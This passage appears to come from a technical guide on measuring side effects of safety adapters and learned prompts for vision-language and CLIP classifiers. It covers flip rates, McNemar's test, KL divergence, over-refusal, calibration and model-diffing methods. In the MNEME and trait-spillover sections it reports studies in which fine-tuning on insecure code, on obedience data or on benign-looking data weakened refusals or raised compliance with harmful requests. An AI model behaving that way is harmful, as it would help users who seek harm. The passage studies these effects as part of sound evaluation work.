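| Base model wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Let $b$ be the 60 lost answers, $c$ the 50 gained ones and $N$ the number of questions. The accuracy change is

$$\Delta A = \frac{c-b}{N} = \frac{50-60}{1000} = -1\text{ percentage point}$$

Gains cancel losses in this formula, which is its blind spot. Correctness changed on $(b+c)/N$, or 11%, of the questions.

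The flip rate also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. With $y_i$ for the base model's answer to question $i$, $y'_i$ for the adapted model's, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i \neq y'_i]$$

If each question has one correct answer, $F$ is at least 11% here, and higher if the models gave different wrong answers to some of the 250 questions that both missed. The flip rate doesn't show whether a change was for the better. It also works only for answers that are easy to compare, such as option letters, numbers or labels, because two well-written descriptions of the same lamp will almost always differ in some word.

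Compressing a language model often makes it gain and lose many correct answers in nearly equal numbers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) stored text models' weights in fewer bits. Accuracy usually changed by 2 points or less, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. They call only these switches "flips". Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised their counts on multiple-choice tests by another 20% to 40%.

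They explain the balance by how close the top two answers were. A model tends to be less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes more of them, and some become correct. In one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Safety training isn't a random disturbance, so losses could exceed gains by a wider margin after adaptation. Still, near-equal accuracy is no evidence that the answers stayed the same.

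McNemar's test checks whether the adapted model has become worse or better overall. It ignores the 890 questions on which the models were both right or both wrong. If adaptation caused no net gain or loss, each of the other 110 would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-50)^2}{110} = 0.91$$

The statistic of 0.91 is below 3.84, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. Its p-value is about 0.34, meaning that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which used the test to compare detectors of machine-written text, subtracts 1 from $|b-c|$ before squaring when at least 25 items changed, and uses exact binomial probabilities when fewer did. Subtracting 1 here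 gives a statistic of 0.74, which is also not significant.

So the net loss in accuracy isn't significant, but behaviour has plainly changed. An 11% change is several times what Kübler and colleagues saw from reruns. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy change runs from about −3.1 to +1.1 points, so a loss of 3 points would still fit the data.

Pairing the two models' answers by question gives a standard error of 1.0 point for the difference, compared with 2.1 points if the developer treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions. A small loss is easiest to detect when few other answers change. If the adapted model had lost 10 correct answers and gained none, accuracy would have fallen by the same 1 point, but the exact test would give a p-value of 0.002.

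Dutta and colleagues recommend the number of flips as a measure of quality, but Kübler and colleagues disagree. In the latter's tests, two compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter model had similar flip rates, changing correctness on 8.7% and 9.0% of the questions, but only one lost accuracy. Its loss was 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. The disagreement matters less for a safety classifier, because the developer can use separate measures for the size of the change and its direction. The flip rate shows how much the added part changed ordinary answers, and McNemar's test shows whether it made them worse on balance.

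If each of the seven groups is tested separately at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, at least one will come out significant about 30% of the time even if the added part does nothing. Kübler and colleagues offer two remedies. Pooling all the changed items into one test works best when the loss is spread across tasks. When the loss is confined to a single task, such as reading text, they compare the largest standardised loss in any group with simulated coin tosses for all the groups at once.

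They also suggest saving money by dropping questions whose answers rarely switch between right and wrong. In ten runs with some added randomness, the base model got 5,604 of 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions either right every time or wrong every time, and a test set without those questions still included more than 85% of the changes from compression. This shortcut is risky for a safety classifier, because if training has taught the model to answer "safe" to everything, its answers to the easy questions will change too.

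### Changes in probability

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between two probability distributions. If the base model gives answer $a$ to question $i$ the probability $p_i(a)$ and the adapted model gives it $q_i(a)$, the average KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{q_i(a)}$$

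It is zero only if all the probabilities match. For longer answers, the developer can give both models the base model's answer as context and compare their predictions at each token.

KL divergence measures how much the answer probabilities shift, not whether the answer changes. If a yes-or-no question goes from 90% yes to 60% yes, the answer is still yes, but the divergence is 0.226. If another goes from 52% yes to 48% yes, the answer changes to no, but the divergence is only 0.003. A few large shifts that change no answers can therefore dominate the average divergence.

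Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this problem on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 text models. The same KL value corresponded to very different numbers of changed tokens, with a conversion factor that varied fourfold across models and collections of text. An alternative is the total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

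$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|p_i(a)-q_i(a)\right|$$

The flip rate was close to this number, with a median ratio of 1.05 and ratios between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. Felicio compared pairs of compression methods from different settings whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Ranking by KL put the pair in the wrong order in 11% of cases, and ranking by total variation did so in 1%.

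The ratio may not hold for a safety adapter. Compression lowered the leading answer's probability about as often as it raised it, whereas safety training may push consistently towards one label. A developer who has both models should count flips directly and use the probabilities as an early warning, because an answer that fell from 90% to 60% could change with a little more training.

### Labels, refusals and confidence

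To catch verdicts that nobody asked for, the developer calculates the share of $N$ unrelated questions that get a safety label as the answer:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y'_i \text{ is a safety label}\,]$$

The test set should leave out questions to which "safe" is a sensible answer, such as whether two bottles can share a cupboard. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that VLMs follow instructions less well after fine-tuning on common datasets, which is a reason to run this check. The measure detects only the crudest failures, so it would miss a case where a customer who used to get a helpful paragraph about the lamp now gets three words.

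The false-positive rate applies to pictures that the model is supposed to label. It is the share of harmless pictures with an unsafe score $s_i$ at or above the threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(t) = \frac{\text{number of harmless pictures with } s_i \ge t}{\text{number of harmless pictures}}$$

The developer sets the threshold $t$ on held-out uploads from the safety task and then keeps it fixed. Suppose the company accepts false alarms on 1% of ordinary listings and chooses $t$ accordingly. If the same threshold flags 6% of toy guns and mannequins, sellers of those goods face six times the false-alarm rate. Choosing a new threshold for those goods would bring the measured rate back to 1%, but the live system has only one threshold. The base model needs its own threshold, set to give the same 1% on the same uploads, because its scores may run higher or lower overall. Because a classifier that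 never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero, the developer has to read the rate together with the share of harmful pictures that the classifier catches.

For requests that need an answer, the over-refusal rate is the share of a set $H$ of harmless requests that the model refuses:

$$R = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\mathbf{1}[\text{the model refuses request } i]$$

The side effect is the adapted model's refusal rate minus the base model's. Ren and colleagues and Shayegani and colleagues both used another language model to decide which responses were refusals, and Ren and colleagues also counted indirect refusals. A person should check a sample of these decisions, particularly when the adapted model refuses in a new style that the judging model might misread. A wrong answer also counts as a success under this measure, as long as the model didn't refuse.

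A classifier's confidence matters because the company may block uploads automatically when the model is sure and send the rest to moderators. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the labelled pictures into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

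Here $n_m$ is the number of pictures in bin $m$. If the adapted model labels 200 unfamiliar pictures with 95% confidence and gets 140 right, its ECE is 0.25. A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful, though. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every picture and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help decide which pictures a moderator should see. ECE also depends on the number of bins and is fairly noisy for small groups.

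Studies of learned prompts for CLIP often combine accuracy on the classes used in training, $A_{\text{old}}$, with accuracy on classes the prompt never saw, $A_{\text{new}}$. They use the harmonic mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores are far apart:

$$H_m = \frac{2\,A_{\text{old}}\,A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}}+A_{\text{new}}}$$

For a safety classifier, the old classes would be the harm types in the training data, and the new ones the types left out. A prompt that scores 90% on old classes and 50% on new ones has a harmonic mean of 64.3%, compared with an ordinary average of 70%. But the harmonic mean can still hide a side effect. If the base model scores 70% on both and the adapted model scores 90% on old classes and 60% on new ones, the harmonic mean rises from 70% to 72%, even though accuracy on unfamiliar harm has dropped by 10 points. Judging a classifier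 by this measure therefore also requires the two separate accuracies and the base model's results on the same classes.

### Looking for changes nobody listed

All of these tests depend on somebody thinking of the right inputs. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to find side effects without a list of such inputs by comparing a language model's internal vectors before and after training. Their method, MNEME, doesn't require the training data or a benchmark, but it does require access to the internals of both versions of the model.

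It starts by running about 200 million tokens of general text or chat through both models and recording the vectors from one middle layer. For each token, this gives a vector $a^{(b)}$ from the base model and $a^{(f)}$ from the fine-tuned one. A small network called a crosscoder then learns to describe both vectors with one list of features, $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\Psi([a^{(b)};a^{(f)}])\big), \qquad \hat a^{(b)} = zD^{(b)}, \qquad \hat a^{(f)} = zD^{(f)}$$

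The encoder $\Psi$ takes both vectors as input, and the decoders $D^{(b)}$ and $D^{(f)}$ each reconstruct one of them. Training minimises the reconstruction errors. For each token, TopK keeps about 100 of the roughly 100,000 features and sets the rest to zero. Because so few are active at a time, each feature tends to represent something a person can recognise, such as religious language or statistical significance.

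MNEME next estimates how strongly each feature contributes to each model's vectors. A feature that is stronger after training counts as amplified, and a weaker one as suppressed. Finally, a large language model reads the passages that most strongly activate each changed feature, writes a short description of the feature and assigns it to a subject. MNEME predicts that behaviour has changed in the resulting list of subjects.

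Kassem and colleagues tested this in three scenarios. They removed knowledge useful for weapons from three models, which could also damage the models' knowledge of ordinary science. They trained another model on insecure code, which is known to cause harmful answers on unrelated topics (emergent misalignment). They also fine-tuned a chat model on data that looks harmless but weakens its refusals. They compared MNEME with random choice and with a naive baseline in which GPT-4o predicted the side effects from the training topic.

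| Scenario and target | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed weapons knowledge: affected school and university subjects | 92–98% | well below MNEME | 47% |
| Insecure code: affected subjects | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Insecure code: features linked to harmful answers | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Ten examples of absolute obedience: features linked to harmful answers | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
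| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset: features linked to harmful answers | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 95%, but its detailed results give 98%. Its introduction gives 50% for emergent misalignment, but the results give 68.2%. The scores for subjects and for harmful answers also measure different things. For subjects, a prediction was counted as right if it agreed with a benchmark of academic questions. For harmful answers, one language model matched feature descriptions to harmful instructions or responses, and the score was the overlap with amplified features, so it doesn't measure what share of all harmful behaviour the method would find. Even on subjects, recall after the insecure-code training was 63%, so MNEME missed more than a third of the affected subjects. On Alpaca, simply asking GPT-4o worked slightly better.

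A safety adapter may be an especially hard case because its training is narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes narrow fine-tuning makes. A developer has good reason to test reading text if MNEME flags it as a changed area, but learns little if MNEME flags nothing.

### What a VLM version would need

Kassem and colleagues built MNEME for language models, and several parts would have to change for a VLM. The data would have to be pictures with questions instead of general text. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used 50,000 pairs from VQAv2 to train a related kind of feature finder on three VLMs. They compared a language model with its multimodal version to find out what changes when the model learns to process images. A developer of a safety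 classifier would instead compare one VLM with and without the learned prompt or adapter, and would also need documents, product photographs and unsafe pictures in the data.

Image tokens and text tokens also need separate treatment. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of one such VLM, about 90% of the tokens came from images. Features trained on text tokens left 0.5% of the variation unexplained, compared with 3.7% for image tokens, so both studies used text tokens for their comparisons. Text tokens carry some of the picture's content, but comparing them alone could miss a change confined to the image tokens.

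A soft prompt's vectors exist in only one of the two models, so the crosscoder would have to skip them and compare the tokens that both inputs share. If the prompt comes after the picture, only the tokens after the prompt are worth comparing.

A feature may also react to the question's wording and not to the picture. Batra and colleagues tested for this by replacing the original questions with neutral ones, such as a request to describe how items are arranged, and keeping only features that still responded. About 60% of their candidate spatial features passed. They then removed individual features from the model's computation. Removing the top spatial features lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 6% to 31% and changed general question answering by at most 1.5%. MNEME doesn't include this removal step and finds only correlations, so a VLM version would benefit from adding it.

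A CLIP classifier with a learned text prompt doesn't need any of this. Its image vectors stay the same, so any change must come from the text vectors, which the developer can compare directly.

### Predicting side effects from the training data

It would be cheaper still to spot a side effect before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a way to do this for language models, called Manipulating Data Features. They run each of the $n$ training examples through the untrained base model, take the internal vector $h_i^{(l)}$ of the last token at each layer $l$, and average over the examples. Then they add this average to the base model's own vectors $a^{(l)}$ while it answers test questions:

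$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answers shift, the method predicts that training on the data would shift them in the same direction. The method took around 450 seconds of GPU time on Qwen3-14B, while LoRA training took 1,708 to 2,519 seconds.

The training sets looked harmless but carried a hidden preference. The base model named the panda as its favourite animal 13.4% of the time. The method predicted 25.8% after training, and the actual rate was 30.0%. For Ronald Reagan as favourite leader, it predicted a rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but training raised the rate to 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training cut the rate to 3.4%. The predictions also look better than they would in practice, because the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 8 and reported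 the best result. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can't know which value that is.

The marketplace could still try the method on its 3,000 labelled uploads. If it adds their average vector while the base model answers questions about lamps, the answers might drift towards one-word verdicts. Because the study covered neither images nor safety labels, such drift would only be a reason to run extra tests after training, and the marketplace would still need all its planned tests if it saw none.

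## Separating the adapter's effect from noise

The two models' answers can differ for reasons unrelated to what the adapter learned about safety. Some answers change between runs of the same unmodified model because the hardware rounds sums differently. Others would change with any extra vectors in the input, or after training on any subject. A developer can test each explanation with a control that keeps the suspected cause but leaves out the safety task.

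| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Base model run twice | answers vary from run to run |
| Written safety instruction in place of the soft prompt | any mention of safety changes the answers |
| Random vectors of the same size | any extra vectors change the answers |
| Adapter trained for as many steps on an unrelated task | any training changes the answers |
| Several training seeds | one training run was unusual |

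Only the second base run helps determine whether the adapter changed anything. Terser answers about lamps are still a side effect for customers, even if training on any subject would have caused them. The other controls help find the cause, which determines the remedy. If training itself does the damage, better safety examples won't help much, but fewer training steps might.

### Why the base model disagrees with itself

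Even at temperature zero, two runs can differ because computers store numbers with limited precision, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast serving software this order depends on the shape of the calculation, so a request can give different results alone and in a batch with others. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, which one is selected depends on the last digits.

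*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In one example, the probability of the next word was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but in another run "have" was 0.01 points more likely. In the common 16-bit format, BF16, the accuracy of two ordinary chat models had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.9 points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation reached 9 points on a small maths test for a model that writes long chains of reasoning. With 32-bit numbers, it was below 0.4 points for all four models on the same benchmarks.

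An exact repeat of the base run can miss this variation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt in five batch contexts. Only the batch of eight gave a different text from the prompt run alone, starting at the 58th token. The second base run should therefore use a different batch size or input order. Both models also need the same number format, because Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs from one model on identical hardware just by switching between two 16-bit formats.

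### Replacing the learned prompt

For the written control, the developer replaces the soft prompt with a sentence such as "Check the picture for nudity, gore and firearms". The base model then answers the questions about lamps with that sentence in its input. If it also starts replying "safe", the learned vectors aren't needed to explain the verdicts.

The hard part is writing a sentence that matches what the soft prompt learned. Looking up the nearest word to each vector doesn't reveal it. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained soft prompts for six language models, and 84% to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to the token they started from. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had the prompted model describe its training images, condensed the descriptions into an instruction and gave that to the base model. It also repeated the procedure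 without the soft prompt, because descriptions from the unaided model might have worked just as well.

Any inserted sentence also makes the input longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), a study of worked examples in prompts, recommends random text of equal length as a further control, which requires one extra run per example.

Inserting random vectors instead of a learned prompt tests whether insertion alone causes a side effect. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) inserted 10 to 20 random vectors with the same mean and variance as a language model's embedding table. Placed at the front of the input, they lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 85.75% to 76.30%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MMLU exam questions barely changed, going from 73.14% to 72.90%. A nine-point drop in Llama's maths accuracy after adding a safety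 prompt would therefore not be evidence that safety training harms maths.

The same researchers replaced all the trained vectors of three published soft-prompt methods with random ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 went from 72.33% to 75.13% for the first method, from 74.07% to 73.80% for the second and from 72.87% to 73.67% for the third, so the training had added little that this test could detect. The vectors could still affect the model, since accuracy fell to 4.20% when the researchers trained one of the prompts with a learning rate 1,000 times higher.

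Some trained soft prompts do more than random vectors. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, a trained maths prompt removed 86.8% of the KL divergence between a model and the stronger model it was learning to imitate, while the prompt's random starting point removed 2%. A safety prompt that labels uploads well has probably also learned something that random vectors lack. But on questions about lamps, which weren't part of its training, random vectors might still have as much effect as the learned ones.

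A random control prompt must have the same number of vectors as the trained prompt, with the same lengths, because longer vectors may draw more attention. Shuffling the numbers within each trained vector preserves its length exactly. One random draw isn't enough. *GEMS* (2026) tested random vectors in 18 conditions and found that they made a chosen group of words more probable between 10% and 76% of the time, depending on the condition. The equivalent control for an adapter is a pair of random matrices, scaled so that their product is as large as the trained $BA$.

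### Training on something else

The marketplace could train a second adapter on the same 3,000 uploads, labeled by whether the seller took the photograph indoors or outdoors. It would keep the rank, learning rate, number of steps and one-word answer format the same. If this adapter also shortens the answers about lamps, the safety labels are not the cause. The marketplace still couldn't tell whether the cause is the one-word format or training in general. To test the format, it would need to train another adapter on full-sentence answers.

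Training two adapters for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee equal changes to the weights. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared five kinds of training input for a language model, including maths problems, unrelated exam questions and random tokens, with 16 or 32 runs of each. It cautions that matching the training settings, and even measuring the size of the adapters, doesn't make the effective weight changes equal. Reporting the size of $BA$ for both adapters is still worthwhile, since a large gap would make the comparison hard to interpret.

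In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a side effect is independent of what the training taught. They worked with language models and personality-like traits such as narcissism, cooperation and willingness to take risks, not with images or safety labels. For each of 24 traits, they trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on 50 answers expressing the trait, mostly generated with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They did this for Qwen3.5-9B, the version of that model before chat training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. With batches of eight and a single pass through the data, the two Qwen models received only about seven updates per trait.

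Each adapted model then answered at least 100 test questions on every trait, and another language model scored the answers. The spillover $S(A \to B)$ is the change in trait $B$ after training on trait $A$, measured in standard deviations of the rescaled scores. Hunter and colleagues also trained three adapters per model on datasets built in the same way but meant to teach "nothing in particular". As a further estimate of what training does regardless of topic, they calculated drift, the average spillover onto $B$ from all the other trained traits:

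$$\hat S(A \to B) = \operatorname{mean}_{A' \neq A,\,B}\; S(A' \to B)$$

This forecast uses no information about $A$, yet its rank correlation with the measured spillover was ρ = 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Forecasts from the "nothing in particular" adapters scored 0.34, and those from Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the definitions and test questions, scored about 0.35. The best predictor, at 0.71, was the result of the same training on the other two models.

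Without such a baseline, it is easy to credit the wrong cause. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 across the three models, but cooperation may not explain all of that rise. On Qwen3.5-9B, training on other traits raised compliance by an average of 0.56, and training on the neutral data raised it by 0.15. Across traits, that model drifted towards its version from before chat training (ρ = 0.88). Hunter and colleagues suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes some of what chat training instilled.

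Drift partly reflects trait content as well as the general effect of training, because the other 23 traits in the average include close relatives, such as narcissism and power-seeking. The neutral adapters are the cleaner control, and they predicted less. A correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variation in ranks unexplained, and each trait adapter comes from one training run. It is unknown how large the drift would be for a VLM trained on one-word verdicts, but the reasons for training a neutral adapter alongside the safety adapter still apply.

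The neutral examples should also come from the same source as the safety examples. In an earlier experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hunter and colleagues found that the trained model's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the neutral answers. The correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for GPT-4.1-mini, but no better than chance for Nemotron.

### Fifteen wordings of one instruction

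Rewording the instruction can also change the labels. Weng and colleagues measured how much in seven VLMs with frozen weights: three Qwen3-VL models and one each from the InternVL, Gemma, MiniCPM and Llama families. They used 2,037 images from UnsafeBench and 4,031 image-question pairs from HoliSafe-Bench. They tested every input with 15 instructions that set the same task and required the label, U or S, as the first token. Five instructions allowed nothing after the label, five allowed a short explanation, and five allowed a continuation in some format.

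Each input received 15 unsafe scores between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of these scores, averaged over inputs, was between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and dataset. Allowing an explanation made little difference, since 87% of the variance was among instructions with the same output format. The models were also wrong most often on the inputs with the least stable scores. Qwen3-VL-8B mislabelled 46% of UnsafeBench images in the least stable tenth and 17% in the most stable tenth.

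This spread is a useful baseline for judging a learned prompt's effect. For an input with a standard deviation of 0.24, two wordings picked at random differ by roughly 0.34, which is $\sqrt 2$ times as much. A soft prompt that raises a toy gun's score from 0.30 to 0.50 has therefore changed it no more than a paraphrase might. The change is still real for a company that uses one fixed wording, and it can push a picture over the threshold.

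If the adapter raises every picture's score by 0.1, the change is well inside the spread for a typical picture, but it could raise the false-alarm rate above what any of the 15 wordings produces. The developer should also calculate the false-alarm rate for each wording and compare the adapted model's rate with that range. The range may be wide. Weng and colleagues cite *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, in which paraphrasing the policy changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 points.

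It is better still to run both models under all $K$ wordings and average the difference. With $s_{ik}$ for the base model's score on input $i$ under wording $k$, and $s'_{ik}$ for the adapted model's, the effect is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(s'_{ik}-s_{ik}\right)$$

If the difference is large with the wording used in training and near zero with the other wordings, the soft prompt's effect depends on the training wording.

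Weng and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over the wordings when a developer has no labelled examples. The average had a lower negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is heaviest for confident errors, than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging three wordings gave about 60% of the benefit of averaging 15. If the developer has labelled examples that resemble the live data, they advise choosing and calibrating one wording, which needs only one query per input. If the live data may differ from the labelled examples, they advise calibrating the average.

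Thresholds chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate on UnsafeBench gave 16% to 20% on HoliSafe-Bench, with or without calibration. A safety adapter whose false-alarm rate triples on unfamiliar pictures may therefore be no worse than the base model, which is another reason to measure both on the same pictures.

### Seeds and sample size

The random seed sets the order of the training examples and often the starting values of the added parameters. It can matter a great deal: one soft prompt for object detection, described earlier, scored between 13.7 and 28.8 with three different seeds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this kind of variation, which comes from the model, from variation in which questions happen to be in the test. Repeating the training on a fixed set of questions reveals only the former. If the average change differs from seed to seed with standard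 deviation $\sigma_s$ and from question to question with $\sigma_q$, then $S$ seeds and $N$ questions give a standard error of roughly

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N}}$$

With a $\sigma_s$ of 3 points and three seeds, adding more questions can't bring the error below 1.7 points. This limit matters for claims about a method, such as "rank-16 adapters don't harm reading". A company that will deploy one particular adapter can test that adapter and ignore variation between seeds until it retrains.

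Averaging over a model's repeated answers can make a small paired test much more sensitive. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Pairing alone can detect a difference of about 8 points between two models, while pairing and averaging together can detect a difference of between 2 and 4 points.

Rare failures need far more inputs. If failures occur at rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% for 3,000 trials gives

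$$p = 1-0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If a test finds no failures in 3,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 1,000 failures per million. For any large test with no failures in $n$ trials, this upper limit is about $3/n$. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises it to 0.16%. The trials must be independent, so 1,000 pictures tested with three seeds don't count as 3,000 trials, and neither do 3,000 photographs of the same ten toy guns.

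Suppose the adapter raises the false-positive rate on harmless images from 0.2% to 0.5%. That adds 3,000 false positives per million harmless images, but only 3 in a test of 1,000. Even if the adapted model flags the same two images as the base model and three new ones, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the developer needs about 2,600 harmless images if the adapter only adds false positives, and about 6,100 if the two models flag entirely different images.

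### Setting the margin before the test

An acceptable margin is the largest deterioration the company will tolerate. The company should base it on the consequences of a failure in live use, not on how noisy the test is. If the marketplace receives a million harmless uploads a month and its moderators have time to review 1,000 more wrongly flagged ones, the margin for false alarms is 0.1 percentage points. To show that the adapter stays within that margin, the company needs a test with no new false alarms in 3,000 harmless uploads, or at most one new false alarm if it tests about 4,750.

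The adapter should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval is within the margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a test with ten pictures will hardly ever find one. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions about pictures, the interval for the accuracy change ran from −3.1 to +1.1 points, so the adapter fails with a margin of 2 points and passes with a margin of 4. Evaluators should choose the margin before seeing the interval, because afterward they could pick one wide enough to pass any adapter.

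The margin also determines how many questions the test needs. If 11% of the answers switch between right and wrong, as in that example, and the true net loss is zero, the adapter would still fail a 1,000-question test with a 2-point margin about half the time. With about 2,200 questions, it would pass 80% of the time.

Before the first run, the developer should write down the margin of change they will accept for each group of inputs, along with the threshold, the wordings and the number of seeds. The margins can differ, since a change of 2 points may be tolerable for questions about screws but far too much for requests to make poisonous gas. If the adapter fails and the developer retrains it, the next test should use new inputs, because with enough attempts on the same ones, an adapter will eventually pass by luck.

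## Learned prompts on CLIP: unseen classes and unreliable confidence

Researchers have studied the side effects of learned prompts longest on CLIP. CLIP classifiers are also the simplest to analyse, because a prompt on the text side leaves the image vectors unchanged.

### Q16, a safety classifier made of two vectors

Q16 is named after the sixteenth question on a form for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Schramowski and colleagues wrote two sentences, "This image is about something negative" and "This image is about something positive", and passed them through CLIP's text encoder once. Training then adjusted the two resulting vectors directly, so the finished classifier consists only of those two vectors.

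The loss is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(y_i \mid v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the frozen vector of picture $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $p$ is the softmax probability of that label. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The training pictures came from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of 2,941 photographs. Raters had judged whether each picture portrays something immoral or moral, according to *Inferring Offensiveness in Images from Natural Language Supervision* (Schramowski and Kersting, 2021), an earlier version of the work. The 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 became the negative examples, and the 712 above 3.5 became the positive ones. The 1,267 pictures in between were not used for training or testing.

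With about 60 training pictures, CLIP exceeded 90% accuracy on held-out SMID pictures. With the full training set of 1,506, the best CLIP variant reached 96.3%. An image classifier pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs reached at most 85.0%, even when the researchers trained all its weights on SMID. During pretraining, CLIP had evidently learned most of what the task requires.

Schramowski and colleagues then retrained Q16, using only pictures rated below 1.5 as negative examples, and ran it on two datasets. It flagged 40,501 of 1,331,167 ImageNet pictures (3.0%) and 43,395 of 1,743,042 OpenImages pictures (2.5%). The flagged pictures included swastikas, people in Ku Klux Klan robes, and misogynistic pictures that an earlier manual survey had missed. One from OpenImages showed soldiers posing with dead bodies at Abu Ghraib prison.

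Q16 flagged 797 pictures of gas masks, the most of any ImageNet class and about 60% of an average-sized class. It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. In OpenImages, it flagged zombie costumes along with real wounds. The researchers advise having people review flagged pictures instead of deleting them automatically, partly because the labels reflect the views of SMID's raters.

The accuracy figures all come from SMID, so they don't measure how accurate Q16 was on the other two datasets. The counts also don't establish a side effect in the sense used here, because that would require comparing them with the labels CLIP gives the same pictures when it uses the hand-written sentences.

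### Pictures that fit neither label

Gas masks and ticks fit neither label well, which a two-label softmax can't show. If the picture vector $v$ and the text vectors $t_U$ and $t_S$ all have length 1, the softmax for two labels simplifies to

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{v\cdot(t_U-t_S)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The classifier uses only one property of the picture, its position along the line from "safe" to "unsafe". Everything else in the vector, including whatever identifies an X-ray as an X-ray, has no effect on the verdict.

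An X-ray is almost always slightly more similar to one label than to the other, for reasons unrelated to safety. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, a similarity gap of 0.01 gives the closer label a probability of 73%, and a gap of 0.02 gives it 88%.

Leaving out SMID's neutral pictures made this harder to avoid. Q16 was trained only to separate clearly bad pictures from clearly good ones, with no examples where the right answer was "neither". A tick is neither immoral nor praiseworthy, so its label depends on which group it resembles more.

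A developer could train a third vector on neutral pictures, or set a minimum similarity and send a picture to a moderator when its similarity to both labels is below it. A third vector helps only with pictures that resemble the neutral examples, because the three probabilities still have to add up to one. A minimum similarity avoids that problem, but the developer has to choose it using pictures unlike the training data.

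### The loss on classes the prompt never saw

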